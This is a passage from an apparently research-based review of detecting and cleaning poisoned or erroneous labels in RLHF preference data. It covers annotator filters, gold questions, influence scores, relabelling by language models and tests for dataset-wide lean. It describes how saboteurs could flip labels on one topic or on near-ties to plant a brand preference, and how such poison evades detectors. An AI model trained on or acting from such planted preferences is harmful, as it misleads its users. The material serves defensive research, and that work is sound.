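Removing annotators who fail a check can change the preferences measured from the data. The clearest demonstration uses ratings of harmfulness, not preference pairs. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose 150 prompts, deliberately including many borderline cases, and had the same 100 people rate each one from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues then split these people at the median by how inconsistent their ratings were. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether the rating was above 50.

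They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts, but their detailed counts suggest a smaller effect. Keeping only the more consistent half of annotators flipped the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. These total 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported figure seems to combine the two experiments. Removing half the annotators at random would also flip some borderline prompts, but they don't report that baseline.

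The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. Nobody in this dataset rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided that by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. But Li and colleagues had built their collection from variants that ranged from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator who distinguished mild prompts from severe ones within a theme could look inconsistent.

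The more consistent half of annotators also rated content about 13 points more harmful on average. Keeping only their ratings would impose a stricter standard, whether or not the others had been careless. Inconsistency varied smoothly across annotators, with no gap between good and bad ones to suggest a cut-off. Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict inconsistency from demographic or psychological traits, and they leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

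Filters based on agreement pose a more direct risk to annotators with sincere minority preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that, for its 2022 work on InstructGPT, OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Suppose bluntness decides 20% of the pairs, and the researchers dislike blunt answers while some annotators sincerely prefer them. If those annotators are careful and match the researchers on 90% of the remaining pairs, they agree on only 72% of all pairs and fall below the threshold.

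| Annotator | Agreement with the researchers | Result at a 75% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the researchers' taste | 92% | Kept |
| Careful, prefers blunt answers | 72% | Removed |
| Shares their taste, but guesses on a fifth of pairs | 84% | Kept |
| Shares their taste, but reverses every label on 2% of pairs | 90% | Kept |

The filter removes the honest dissenter and keeps both the careless annotator and the saboteur.

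Coyne argues that gold answers and agreement are reasonable tests if annotators are there to apply the designers' own standards to new cases, but not if they are supposed to represent the public, because their disagreement is then part of what the developer wants to learn. Unlike OpenAI's project, Anthropic's 2022 project did not filter on agreement, and it banned only a few people for very poor work. Coyne recommends splitting the task into dimensions and validating each in its own way. A developer could then use gold questions for factual accuracy but not for tone.

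### Changes that a whole group shares

Comparing annotators with one another also fails when their preferences all shift in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material could shift what annotators prefer, for instance towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Annotators who work for one supplier under the same conditions might shift in the same direction. They would still agree with one another, and a reward model trained on their labels would still accurately predict held-out labels from the same group.

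If a fraction f of the labels comes from people in such a state, and the state changes their probability of preferring a given response by d, the average label shifts by f × d. With f = 0.2 and d = 0.15, a response that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%. Hiring more people under the same conditions does not reduce this shift.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If annotators fall into equal clusters of m people, with correlation ρ between labels within a cluster, the effective number of independent judgements is the headcount divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured this correlation among preference annotators.

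The proposed audit tests whether preferences drift during a work session, over calendar time, or on particular topics after a run of distressing prompts. If the records identify annotators, it also tests whether many of them change at once. The auditor must then allow for changes in the prompts, the instructions and the model that wrote the responses, since any of these could produce the same pattern. If the drift disappears after those adjustments, the hypothesis loses support.

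Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan, but no results. Their planned pilot would test whether they can reliably measure emotional style in the answers of three versions of an open model. It could not show that annotators' states had caused any difference. The audit of the labels could still help detect poisoning, because if a group of annotators all start favouring one kind of answer in the same week, that is worth investigating whatever the reason.

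### A saboteur who reverses one topic

Suppose an annotator normally gives the right answer 75% of the time. On one topic, which covers 2% of the items, this person reverses every judgement and is right only 25% of the time. Overall accuracy is

0.98 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.74,

just one point below normal. To detect a one-point drop with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, the developer would need about

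(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 11,600

general gold answers from this one person. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 80% chance of detection.

Six gold questions on the right topic would be enough. A developer who flags any annotator with at most two correct answers would flag an honest annotator 3.8% of the time and the saboteur 83%.

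Agreement is a weaker signal than accuracy. Two honest annotators who are each 75% accurate and make independent mistakes agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. The saboteur agrees with an honest colleague on 37.5% of pairs within the topic but on 62.0% overall, only half a percentage point less than two honest annotators do.

| What the developer measures | Honest annotator | Saboteur | Items needed |
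|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general gold questions | 75% | 74% | about 11,600 |
| Agreement with a colleague on all pairs | 62.5% | 62.0% | about 58,000 |
| Accuracy on gold questions about the topic | 75% | 25% | 6 |
| Agreement with a colleague within the topic | 62.5% | 37.5% | about 27 |

Clearer gold questions make a saboteur easier to detect. If honest annotators get 95% of them right and the saboteur still reverses every answer on the targeted topic, about 1,000 general questions are enough, or two on that topic. But a more careful saboteur could pass this check by answering every clear question correctly and reversing only the close calls.

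### What the defences cost

A developer who does not know which topic the saboteur targets has to test many topics. With 50 topics of equal size and six gold questions on each, an honest annotator would trigger about two false alarms. With fifteen questions per topic and an alarm at five or fewer correct answers, an honest annotator would have about a 4% chance of triggering any false alarm, and the test would still catch the saboteur 85% of the time. This requires 750 gold questions per annotator, far fewer than 11,600 but many more than the few tens to a hundred that Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest. At the 50 cents per label in Ghafouri and colleagues' cost example, the annotator's time alone would cost $375.

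Even this works only if the developer's categories match the saboteur's target. If the target covers only half of a category, accuracy in that category falls to 50% instead of 25%, and the developer needs about 50 questions there instead of 15. A target defined by a phrase or a date could be spread across every category and barely affect accuracy in any of them.

Measuring agreement by topic needs no answer key, but it needs labels from at least two annotators, and many preference pairs have only one. Paying for a second label on 10% of pairs adds roughly 10% to the labelling bill. If a topic makes up 2% of the data, only 0.2% of an annotator's pairs would then be on that topic and have a second label, so the annotator would have to label about 13,500 pairs to produce the necessary 27. Where there is no second label, the developer has to use evidence from other pairs, for example through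 influence scores, which estimate how much one training example raises or lowers the loss on a chosen validation set.

A second label also helps little if the two annotators are colluding. Assigning pairs at random makes this unlikely. If five of 100 annotators collude and each pair goes to two people, both labels will come from colluders on only about 0.2% of pairs, and each colluder will mostly be compared with honest colleagues. However, random assignment makes it harder to send medical questions to people with medical knowledge. It also fails if most of the workforce is colluding, as could happen if a supplier were dishonest. The developer would then need a second supplier to label some of the same pairs. Even a second supplier would not reveal a bias that is already present in the responses and that honest annotators everywhere therefore reinforce.

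Annotators who recognise gold questions can answer them honestly and corrupt the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite earlier work on collusion against gold questions and warn that a small set of these questions leaves the system open to attack. Developers can hide gold questions among ordinary pairs and replace them regularly, but each replacement needs a trusted answer, which may require several experts. Repeated pairs are easier to replace because any ordinary pair can be repeated, but they reveal only inconsistency.

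When checks flag an annotator on only one topic, a person still needs to investigate. An annotator who disagrees with colleagues only on questions about religion may be corrupting the data or may have different religious beliefs. Gold questions can help where the topic has clear factual answers, since a sincere believer has no reason to get those wrong. On matters of taste or value, the developer needs evidence from outside the labels, or has to keep the labels and accept the risk.

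## Scoring individual labels for signs of error or manipulation

Even with only one label per pair, a developer can compute a suspicion score for every label and inspect, discard or give less weight to those that score highest. The scores can be based on another model's predictions, the reward model's confidence, or a small set of trusted examples. Researchers designed most of these scores to find honest mistakes and have rarely tested them on deliberately poisoned labels.

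### Relabelling by a language model

The simplest detection method is to show a language model the prompt and both responses, ask which response is better, and flag the pair if the answer contradicts the label. Yeh and Li (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Clean First, Align Later*. They also used a committee of six public reward models and flagged a pair when more than half scored the rejected response higher.

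The single judge and the committee usually disagreed about pairs whose responses were of similar quality. If both responses were harmful, GPT-4o still had to choose one, and it confirmed the recorded label about half the time. Relabelling is therefore least reliable when the responses are close in quality, which is also when a flipped label is hardest for a reader to notice. It also replaces the annotators' preferences with the model's, so it treats sincere minority preferences as errors and accepts poisoned labels that match the model's bias.

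*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used relabelling on a much larger scale, reducing 40 million pairs to 26 million. People first verified a small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools. For each new pair, the system retrieved similar verified pairs and showed them as examples to several language models, which voted on the label. Over eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model on the results, found its mistakes and relabelled more pairs like those. For the remaining millions of pairs, they skipped relabelling wherever the reward model was confident in the existing label.

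The final reward models led seven benchmarks at the time, so the process improves ordinary data. It is riskier when the data is poisoned, because if the reward model has learned a planted preference, it will be confident in the poisoned labels and nobody will check them again.

### Low confidence in the given label

A reward model's confidence in a label is the probability p that its scores imply for that label. In the car example, p was 0.69 for the honest label and 0.31 for the flipped one. Low confidence makes a label suspicious. Some developers instead use entropy, which measures how close p is to 0.5. Entropy is the same for a label and its reverse, so developers can use it to find uncertain pairs but not to tell which way round a label should be.

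A model's confidence in a label is misleading once the model has trained on the poison. In the experiment by Wu, Hong and colleagues, training raised the share of poisoned labels that the models agreed with from under 7% to about 99%, so labels that would have looked suspicious before training no longer did. A developer should therefore measure confidence with a model that has not seen the suspect pairs. Training on one half of the dataset and scoring the other half is not enough if both halves contain the same kind of poison.

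Valuable labels can also have low confidence. In 2024, Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss, meaning those with the lowest confidence. This weakened their length attack but made the final language model produce harmful answers more often, perhaps because the filter also removed unusual but important safety judgements.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested two reward-based detectors on pairs that attackers had crafted to poison an image generator. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, is the chance that a random poisoned pair gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The detectors had AUCs of 0.657 and 0.670. At a 5% false positive rate, the first caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs and the second caught 4.5%, slightly less than the 5% that random flagging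 would catch. A detector can therefore have an AUC well above 0.5 and still be useless at the low false positive rates developers need.

### Distance from trusted examples

Outlier detectors look for pairs that differ from a trusted set. The developer runs each pair through the reward model and records its internal activity as a long list of numbers, first for the preferred response and then for the rejected one. The Mahalanobis distance of a pair with activity x is

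d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average activity over the trusted pairs and Σ, their covariance matrix, records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction where trusted pairs hardly vary. The nearest-neighbour version simply measures the distance to the k-th closest trusted pair.

Both detectors measure how unusual a pair is, so they help little when an attacker flips labels on genuine texts. Baumgärtner and colleagues concluded in 2024 that detection was also ineffective against the pairs they added, though the two detectors might still do better against new responses than against flipped labels.

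### Deriving the influence score

An influence score uses calculus to approximate how a training pair affects the loss on a trusted validation set. Measuring the effect directly would require retraining the model without the pair, which would take far too much compute to do for every pair.

Let θ stand for all the reward model's trainable parameters, ℓᵢ(θ) for its loss on training pair i, and L(θ) for its average loss over the n training pairs. Training finds the parameters θ* that minimise L. Now give pair i a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + εℓᵢ(θ). At the new minimum, the slope must be zero in every direction:

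∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0.

The gradient ∇ is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓᵢ(θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ*).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which records how quickly each slope changes as the parameters move. Its inverse H⁻¹ converts the pull of one pair into the distance the parameters would actually travel. If V(θ) is the total loss on the validation set, the chain rule gives the influence score:

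I(i) = dV/dε = −∇V(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*).

A positive score means that more weight on the pair would raise the validation loss, so the label is suspicious. Removing the pair corresponds to ε = −1/n and should change the validation loss by about −I(i)/n.

The gradient of the loss on preference pair i is ∇ℓᵢ = −(1 − pᵢ)∇gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and pᵢ = σ(gᵢ) is the model's confidence in the label. Flipping the label reverses ∇gᵢ, so the influence score changes sign if the parameters are held fixed. But the factor 1 − pᵢ is close to zero when the model has fitted the label completely. Influence scores therefore share some of the weakness of confidence scores, because a poisoned label that the model has thoroughly memorised may have a score close to zero.

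As an example, a reward model could score each response by multiplying its length by a single parameter, θ. In every pair, one response is one unit longer than the other, and the longer one won in 62% of the training pairs. Training settles at θ* = 0.5, because σ(0.5) = 0.62. The developer's validation set contains one pair, in which the shorter response was better. At θ*, ∇V = 0.62 and H = 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24.

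| Training pair | Its gradient | Influence score |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response won | −0.38 | +1.0 |
| Shorter response won | +0.62 | −1.6 |

With 1,000 training pairs, removing one pair in which the longer response won would lower the validation loss by about 0.001. All such pairs get the same score, whether the annotator was biased towards length or the longer answer was better. A model with millions of parameters can make finer distinctions, but the score still measures how much a label conflicts with the validation set, not whether the annotator was dishonest.

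### Making the calculation affordable

Min and colleagues computed influence scores for a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. They trained only small add-on layers, but these still had 42 million parameters, so the full Hessian would have about 1.8 million billion entries. They used an earlier approximation called DataInf, which inverts a simplified Hessian for each training pair separately and averages the results. Writing u for ∇V and vₖ for the gradient of training pair k, the score becomes

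I(i) ≈ −(1/nλ) Σₖ [u·vᵢ − (u·vₖ)(vₖ·vᵢ) / (λ + vₖ·vₖ)].

The sum runs over all n training pairs, and λ is a small positive constant that keeps the inversion stable. The dot in u·vᵢ means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The calculation uses only these dot products, so it doesn't require storing the Hessian. Storing the gradients is still a problem, since each takes up 160 MB and 100,000 of them would take up 15.6 TB.

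Min and colleagues contributed a way to compress the gradients. Their program shuffles each gradient's 42 million entries, flips their signs at random, divides them into 65,536 equal bins and adds up the roughly 640 entries in each bin. It uses the same shuffle and sign flips for every gradient. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, the products of matching entries therefore keep their original signs, while the products of non-matching entries have random signs and mostly cancel out. This approximately preserves the original dot product while reducing each gradient to 256 KB, so all 100,000 fit into 24.4 GB.

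Computing and compressing 100,000 gradients took 11.1 hours, and calculating the scores took another 92 seconds. The original DataInf needed 28.8 hours because it had to recompute gradients it could not store. Compression had almost no effect on accuracy. It also lets a developer test a new suspicion quickly, since using a different validation set only requires computing that set's gradients and recalculating the scores.

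### How well influence scores find biased labels

For the length experiment, Min and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's comparisons and simulated annotators who always chose the longer response on 20% of them. The longer response was already the preferred one in most of that 20%, so this meant flipping only 6.56% of the labels in the whole set. For a second experiment, on sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement with the user), they drew another 15,000 pairs and flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour the response that two language models had rated more sycophantic.

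Their validation sets contained preferences opposite to the flipped labels. One had 2,629 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the other had 171 in which they preferred the less sycophantic one. The table gives each detector's AUC and the share of unflipped labels it had to flag to catch 80% of the flipped ones.

| Detector | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy | False positive rate, length | False positive rate, sycophancy |
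|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 | 34% | 51% |
| Low confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 | 64% | 70% |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 | 67% | 72% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 | 70% | 77% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 | 72% | 76% |

Influence scores clearly performed best, even though Min and colleagues had favoured the two distance detectors by using whichever layer of the model gave them the highest AUC. But every flipped label in the length experiment favoured the longer response, so a developer who already suspected length bias could catch all the flips by flagging every pair in which the longer response won. If the pairs that Min and colleagues left alone resembled the 20% they altered, this check would also flag about 72% of the unflipped labels. Its AUC would then be 0.64, higher than that of every detector except influence scores.

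Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which response in each pair was more helpful and honest. At the same false positive rate, the influence detector's true positive rate for length bias was 5.3% higher than GPT-4o's and 25.6% higher than Gemini's. For sycophancy, it was 14.8% higher than GPT-4o's and 11.9% higher than Gemini's. The language models were given only three examples, but giving Gemini as many as 50 did not help. Both models date from 2024, so these gaps may not hold for current models.

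The researchers then applied the length detector to the original, unflipped labels. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the recorded labels.

| Pairs | Label judged wrong | Label judged right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect, length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random, length | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most suspect, sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
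| 100 random, sycophancy | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The detector therefore finds questionable labels in real data as well as artificial flips. This complicates the search for poisoned labels, because ordinary errors will fill the top of the list even when nobody has tampered with the data.

In these experiments, the flips followed a simple rule, and no adversary chose them to avoid detection. An attacker who could guess what the validation set covers would have an incentive to corrupt judgements it does not cover.

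### Why the choice of validation set matters

When Min and colleagues replaced their validation set with pairs in which the longer response had won, the AUC for detecting length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202. This is far worse than guessing, because the detector now scored the biased labels as helpful and the unbiased ones as harmful. A validation set that mixed these pairs with the original kind still worked, but less well than the original targeted set.

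The researchers also tried 145 pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, again choosing those in which the shorter response was better. Its prompts came from real ChatGPT users, and a newer model had written the responses. The AUC was only 0.620, about the same as for low confidence. The new pairs targeted the right bias but represented a different kind of conversation. The size of the set does not explain the drop, since about 50 validation pairs from the original source were enough for good results.

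These results show that an influence score detects harm only to behavior that the validation set measures. The defender must already suspect the kind of shift and have trusted examples of it that resemble the training data. If poisoned labels change the model only when a prompt mentions a certain company, and no validation pair mentions that company, removing those labels will hardly alter the validation loss, so their influence scores will be close to zero. Trying many validation sets takes little compute once the gradients are compressed, but each set needs trusted labels and produces its own false alarms.

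Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) also got a weak result with a general validation set in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*. They trained a small reward model on about 8,500 pairs of summaries and scored those pairs using 100 random validation pairs. Removing the 10% of training pairs with the worst scores raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. When they left out the Hessian and compared gradients directly, the method identified harmful pairs about as well as random selection.

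### Features inside the reward model

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as insults or refusals. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used these features to score safety labels.

They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety pairs and then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the models' activity. For each feature, they compared its total activity in preferred responses, h⁺, with its total in rejected ones, h⁻:

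s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C).

The constant C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative s for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the top 32.

Each response's score is the activity of its safe features minus that of its unsafe features, with the difference divided by the response's length. The pair's score is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. If the preferred response scores 2.5 and the rejected one −2.0, the pair scores 4.5. Flipping the label would change the pair's score to −4.5, so low scores are suspicious.

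Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and retraining raised the smaller reward model's accuracy on a safety benchmark from 92.3% to 94.2%, and the larger one's from 94.9% to 96.5%. Removing more pairs did not help further. Choosing the 4% by GPT-4o-mini's scores instead gave the smaller model an accuracy of 92.6%. The gains are modest compared with the effect of removing random pairs, which left the smaller model's accuracy between 91.2% and 93.0%.

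Shi and colleagues did not measure how many deliberately poisoned labels their score would catch. In one of their examples, a user asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the annotator sensibly preferred writing advice to a refusal that had taken the phrase literally. The pair's score of −1.39 wrongly suggested that the label was unsafe. The score also depends entirely on the 32 chosen features, so it is unlikely to reveal labels that promote a product or favour long answers.

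### Why most flags are wrong

In the earlier example, 1% of a dataset's 100,000 pairs are poisoned. A detector that catches 80% of the poisoned pairs at a 30% false positive rate, slightly better than influence scores did for length bias, would flag 800 of the 1,000 poisoned pairs and 29,700 of the 99,000 clean ones. Only 800 of these 30,500 flags, or 2.6%, would be correct.

A flag multiplies the odds that a pair is poisoned by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Here that ratio is 2.7, which raises the odds from 1:99 to about 1:37. For half the flags to be correct, the ratio would have to be 99, which could mean detecting 80% of poisoned pairs with a false positive rate of about 0.8%.

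Influence scores can reach such ratios when labels have clear right answers. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) relabelled a fifth of the nines as fours in a set of handwritten fours and nines. One threshold caught almost 90% of the false labels and flagged 0.4% of the others. The scores separated the two groups less well on chest X-rays. The table applies several measured rates to the same dataset of 100,000 pairs, assuming the rates would carry over.

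| Detector and target | Poison caught | False positive rate | Pairs flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, length bias | 80% | 34% | about 34,000 | 2.3% |
| Influence, sycophancy | 80% | 51% | about 51,000 | 1.6% |
| Reward score, crafted image pairs | 8.6% | 5% | about 5,000 | 1.7% |
| Influence, handwritten digits | 90% | 0.4% | about 1,300 | 69% |

Preference data have much more ordinary noise than the digits do. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's comparisons are noisy, while human judges found 13% wrong in the random length sample of Min and colleagues. The estimates differ so much because there is no agreed right answer to check labels against. By either estimate, a dataset with 1,000 poisoned labels would also contain well over 10,000 ordinary labeling errors.

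Human review does not solve this. At 50 cents per label, the price Ghafouri and colleagues used, getting a second label for each of 30,500 pairs would cost $15,250. At the accuracy rates in the earlier saboteur example, the new annotators would contradict 62.5% of the poisoned labels and 37.5% of the clean ones. Of the roughly 11,600 contradicted pairs, 4.3% would be poisoned.

The flags are more useful when the developer groups them by annotator. If all the poisoned labels came from five annotators who each corrupted 200 of their 1,000 labels, the detector would flag about 400 labels from each of them, compared with about 300 from an honest annotator. Chance alone typically moves that count by only about 14, so a gap of 100 stands out even though hardly any single flag is reliable. But an honest annotator with unusual tastes could stand out too, and the comparison is impossible if the published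 dataset does not record who labelled what.

### Removing, reversing or down-weighting flagged labels

A developer who cannot tell which flags are correct still has to decide what to do with the flagged pairs. The next table shows how each option affects these 30,500 pairs.

| Treatment | Poisoned share afterwards | Effect on clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 1.0% | None |
| Remove them | 0.29% | 29,700 lost |
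| Reverse their labels | 0.20% | 29,700 labels reversed |
| Count each as a fifth of a pair | 0.48% of total weight | 29,700 lose most of their weight |

Reversal leaves the least poison but does by far the most damage, because it reverses 37 clean labels for every poisoned one it corrects. Removal is safer, but it discards almost a third of the clean labels, and the losses may fall mostly on rare topics and minority preferences. Even after removal, the poisoned share is close to the 0.3% that was enough for the most effective attack by Wu, Wang and colleagues, although the filter would also have removed most of the poisoned labels in an attack of that size.

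Yeh and Li compared removing pairs with reversing their labels on four datasets without planted poison. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each version of the data and scored the resulting models' answers with a separate reward model. These are the results when the committee of six reward models chose the pairs.

| Dataset | Original data | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
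| Anthropic comparisons | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing flagged pairs worked better than reversing their labels on all four datasets, and on three of them reversal was worse than no cleaning. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request that lacked necessary information, which reversing the label cannot fix. However, the scores may exaggerate the benefit of removal, because the reward model that judged the results may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward models used to build the filter. Yeh and Li had no known correct labels to check against, so they could not measure how many bad labels the filters caught or how many good ones they discarded.

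Reversing labels looks better when the developer knows which bias to correct, but it can overcorrect. In their length experiment, Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the highest influence scores and retrained the reward model. The table shows its accuracy on validation pairs where people preferred the shorter response and on pairs where they preferred the longer one.

| Training data | Shorter response preferred | Longer response preferred |
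|---|---|---|
| With 6.56% of labels flipped | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| Then 6.56% reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| Then 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Reversing 9.84% of the labels made the model favour short answers more than training on the original labels did. When the two columns are combined in proportion to their number of pairs, the model trained on the original labels was right only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The experiment therefore shows that reversing labels can change how much a model favours short or long answers, but not that it makes the model more accurate.

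Down-weighting suspect labels avoids a hard cut-off for removing them. *RE-PO* (2025) repeatedly estimates the probability that each label is correct and uses it as the label's weight in training. In one example, the prompt required a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The response labelled as preferred began with the correct number but continued with a long series of unrelated problems and wrong answers, and the method gave the label a weight of 0.037. That label was clearly wrong, but a consistent set of poisoned labels that the model has learned to predict could receive high weights.

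Yang and colleagues rank pairs by how much damage a flipped label could do, rather than judging whether each label is false. The developer supplies an upper limit K on the number of flipped labels, and the method either removes the K highest-ranked pairs or smoothly reduces their weight. In their experiments, removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on those pairs, while down-weighting kept more of the information from unaltered labels. Both options distort training if the data were already clean, and both require K, which a developer will rarely know.

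The explicit bound that Yang and colleagues derive for removal is also never tighter than the bound for removing nothing. With N pairs, K flipped labels can shift the average gradient of ordinary DPO by at most the sum of the K largest damage scores divided by N. The bound for removal includes the same term, to allow for the honest information lost, and adds terms for the flipped labels that removal misses and for reweighting the remaining pairs. The case for removal therefore depends on the experiments, which mostly used simplified models.

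## Testing what a whole dataset teaches

Scores for single labels can miss a preference in the dataset as a whole, because each label may be defensible while together they may favour one kind of answer. A developer can check for this by counting how often responses with a given feature are preferred. If the feature is unknown, software can describe how preferred responses differ from rejected ones, or search for an instruction that would affect a model in the same way as the data.

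### A lean made of close calls

Suppose two answers to a question about buying a car are equally good, but only one recommends a certain brand. Either label would be reasonable, and honest annotators choose the answer with the brand about half the time. Such pairs are probably common. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many recorded choices reflect no real preference.

Suppose people working for the manufacturer label a fifth of these near-ties and always choose the brand. The brand's win rate rises to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%. Honest annotators would have chosen the brand in half of those cases anyway, so only a tenth of the labels on near-ties have changed. If an auditor asked about each one, the annotator could give a sensible reason.

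If the labels have no lean, the number of wins in n near-ties follows a binomial distribution with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. A 60% win rate is 0.1n above the mean, or 0.2√n standard deviations, so the same lean becomes easier to distinguish from chance as n grows.

| Near-ties counted | Wins expected without a lean | Wins at 60% | Chance of at least that many without a lean |
|---|---|---|---|
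| 10 | 5 | 6 | 38% |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 600 | less than 1 in a billion |

If the 1,000 near-ties belong to a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the manufacturer has changed about 100 labels, or 0.1% of the total. Chance cannot plausibly explain the result, but the developer will notice it only by counting how often the brand wins.

A developer who does not know which feature to count can test many. Testing 1,000 features instead of one raises the alarm threshold from about 2 standard deviations to about 4, if the overall risk of a false alarm stays at 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the 60% win rate, the developer would then need about 600 near-ties instead of 190. Testing a thousand times as many features therefore requires only about three times as much data, as long as the right feature is among them.

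Knowing what win rate to expect is harder, because unpoisoned data also favour some kinds of response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people prefer the response that agrees more with the user. The datasets were Anthropic's comparisons, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. A language model graded each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. Its judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human ones in about 92% of test cases.

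| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equal | Preferred response agrees less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Some groups of pairs show larger differences than the averages. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in Anthropic's comparisons and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The researchers reported every group with more than 100 pairs, so these groups may have had only slightly more than 100, which would give a standard error of about 7 points. The lean in Chatbot Arena is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

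There is no evidence that anyone planted these preferences. Some of the lean is also desirable, because in all three datasets people favoured agreement when the user's factual claim was correct. A developer who finds a 10-point gap therefore cannot infer poisoning from its size. Comparing the dataset with trusted data on similar prompts is more informative, but people must also have labelled both in a similar way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think part of the difference between the datasets reflects whether annotators voted for their own favourite or judged with broader values in mind.

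### Describing the preferences in words

Developers cannot list every feature in advance, so two methods try to find the relevant ones automatically. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress a dataset into a short list of written principles, in five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
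2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to many pairs, stating which response it favours or that it is not relevant. The program compares these votes with the labels.
5. The program ranks the principles by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the best ones.

Findeis and colleagues tested the list of principles by giving it to another language model and asking it to predict labels it had not seen. They reversed every label in a set of 648 pairs and derived the principles from half of the pairs. The model correctly predicted 61% of the reversed labels in the other half with the principles, and 34% without them, when it relied on its default preferences. The method can therefore recover an unusual preference, at least one that affects the entire dataset.

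They also used it to look for biases in about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. Where the principle "provides a numbered list format" applied, it predicted the label 73% of the time in AlpacaEval and 72% in PRISM. A preference for neutrality over information predicted 58% of the relevant labels in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena.

By default, the last step discards any principle that is relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. This prevents overfitting, but it would also discard a principle that accurately describes a poisoned topic making up 2% of the data. Findeis and colleagues skipped this step when they searched for biases and chose suspicious principles by hand. A developer looking for poison would have to do the same.

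Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the texts instead of a model's guesses about the labels. Their method has three steps:

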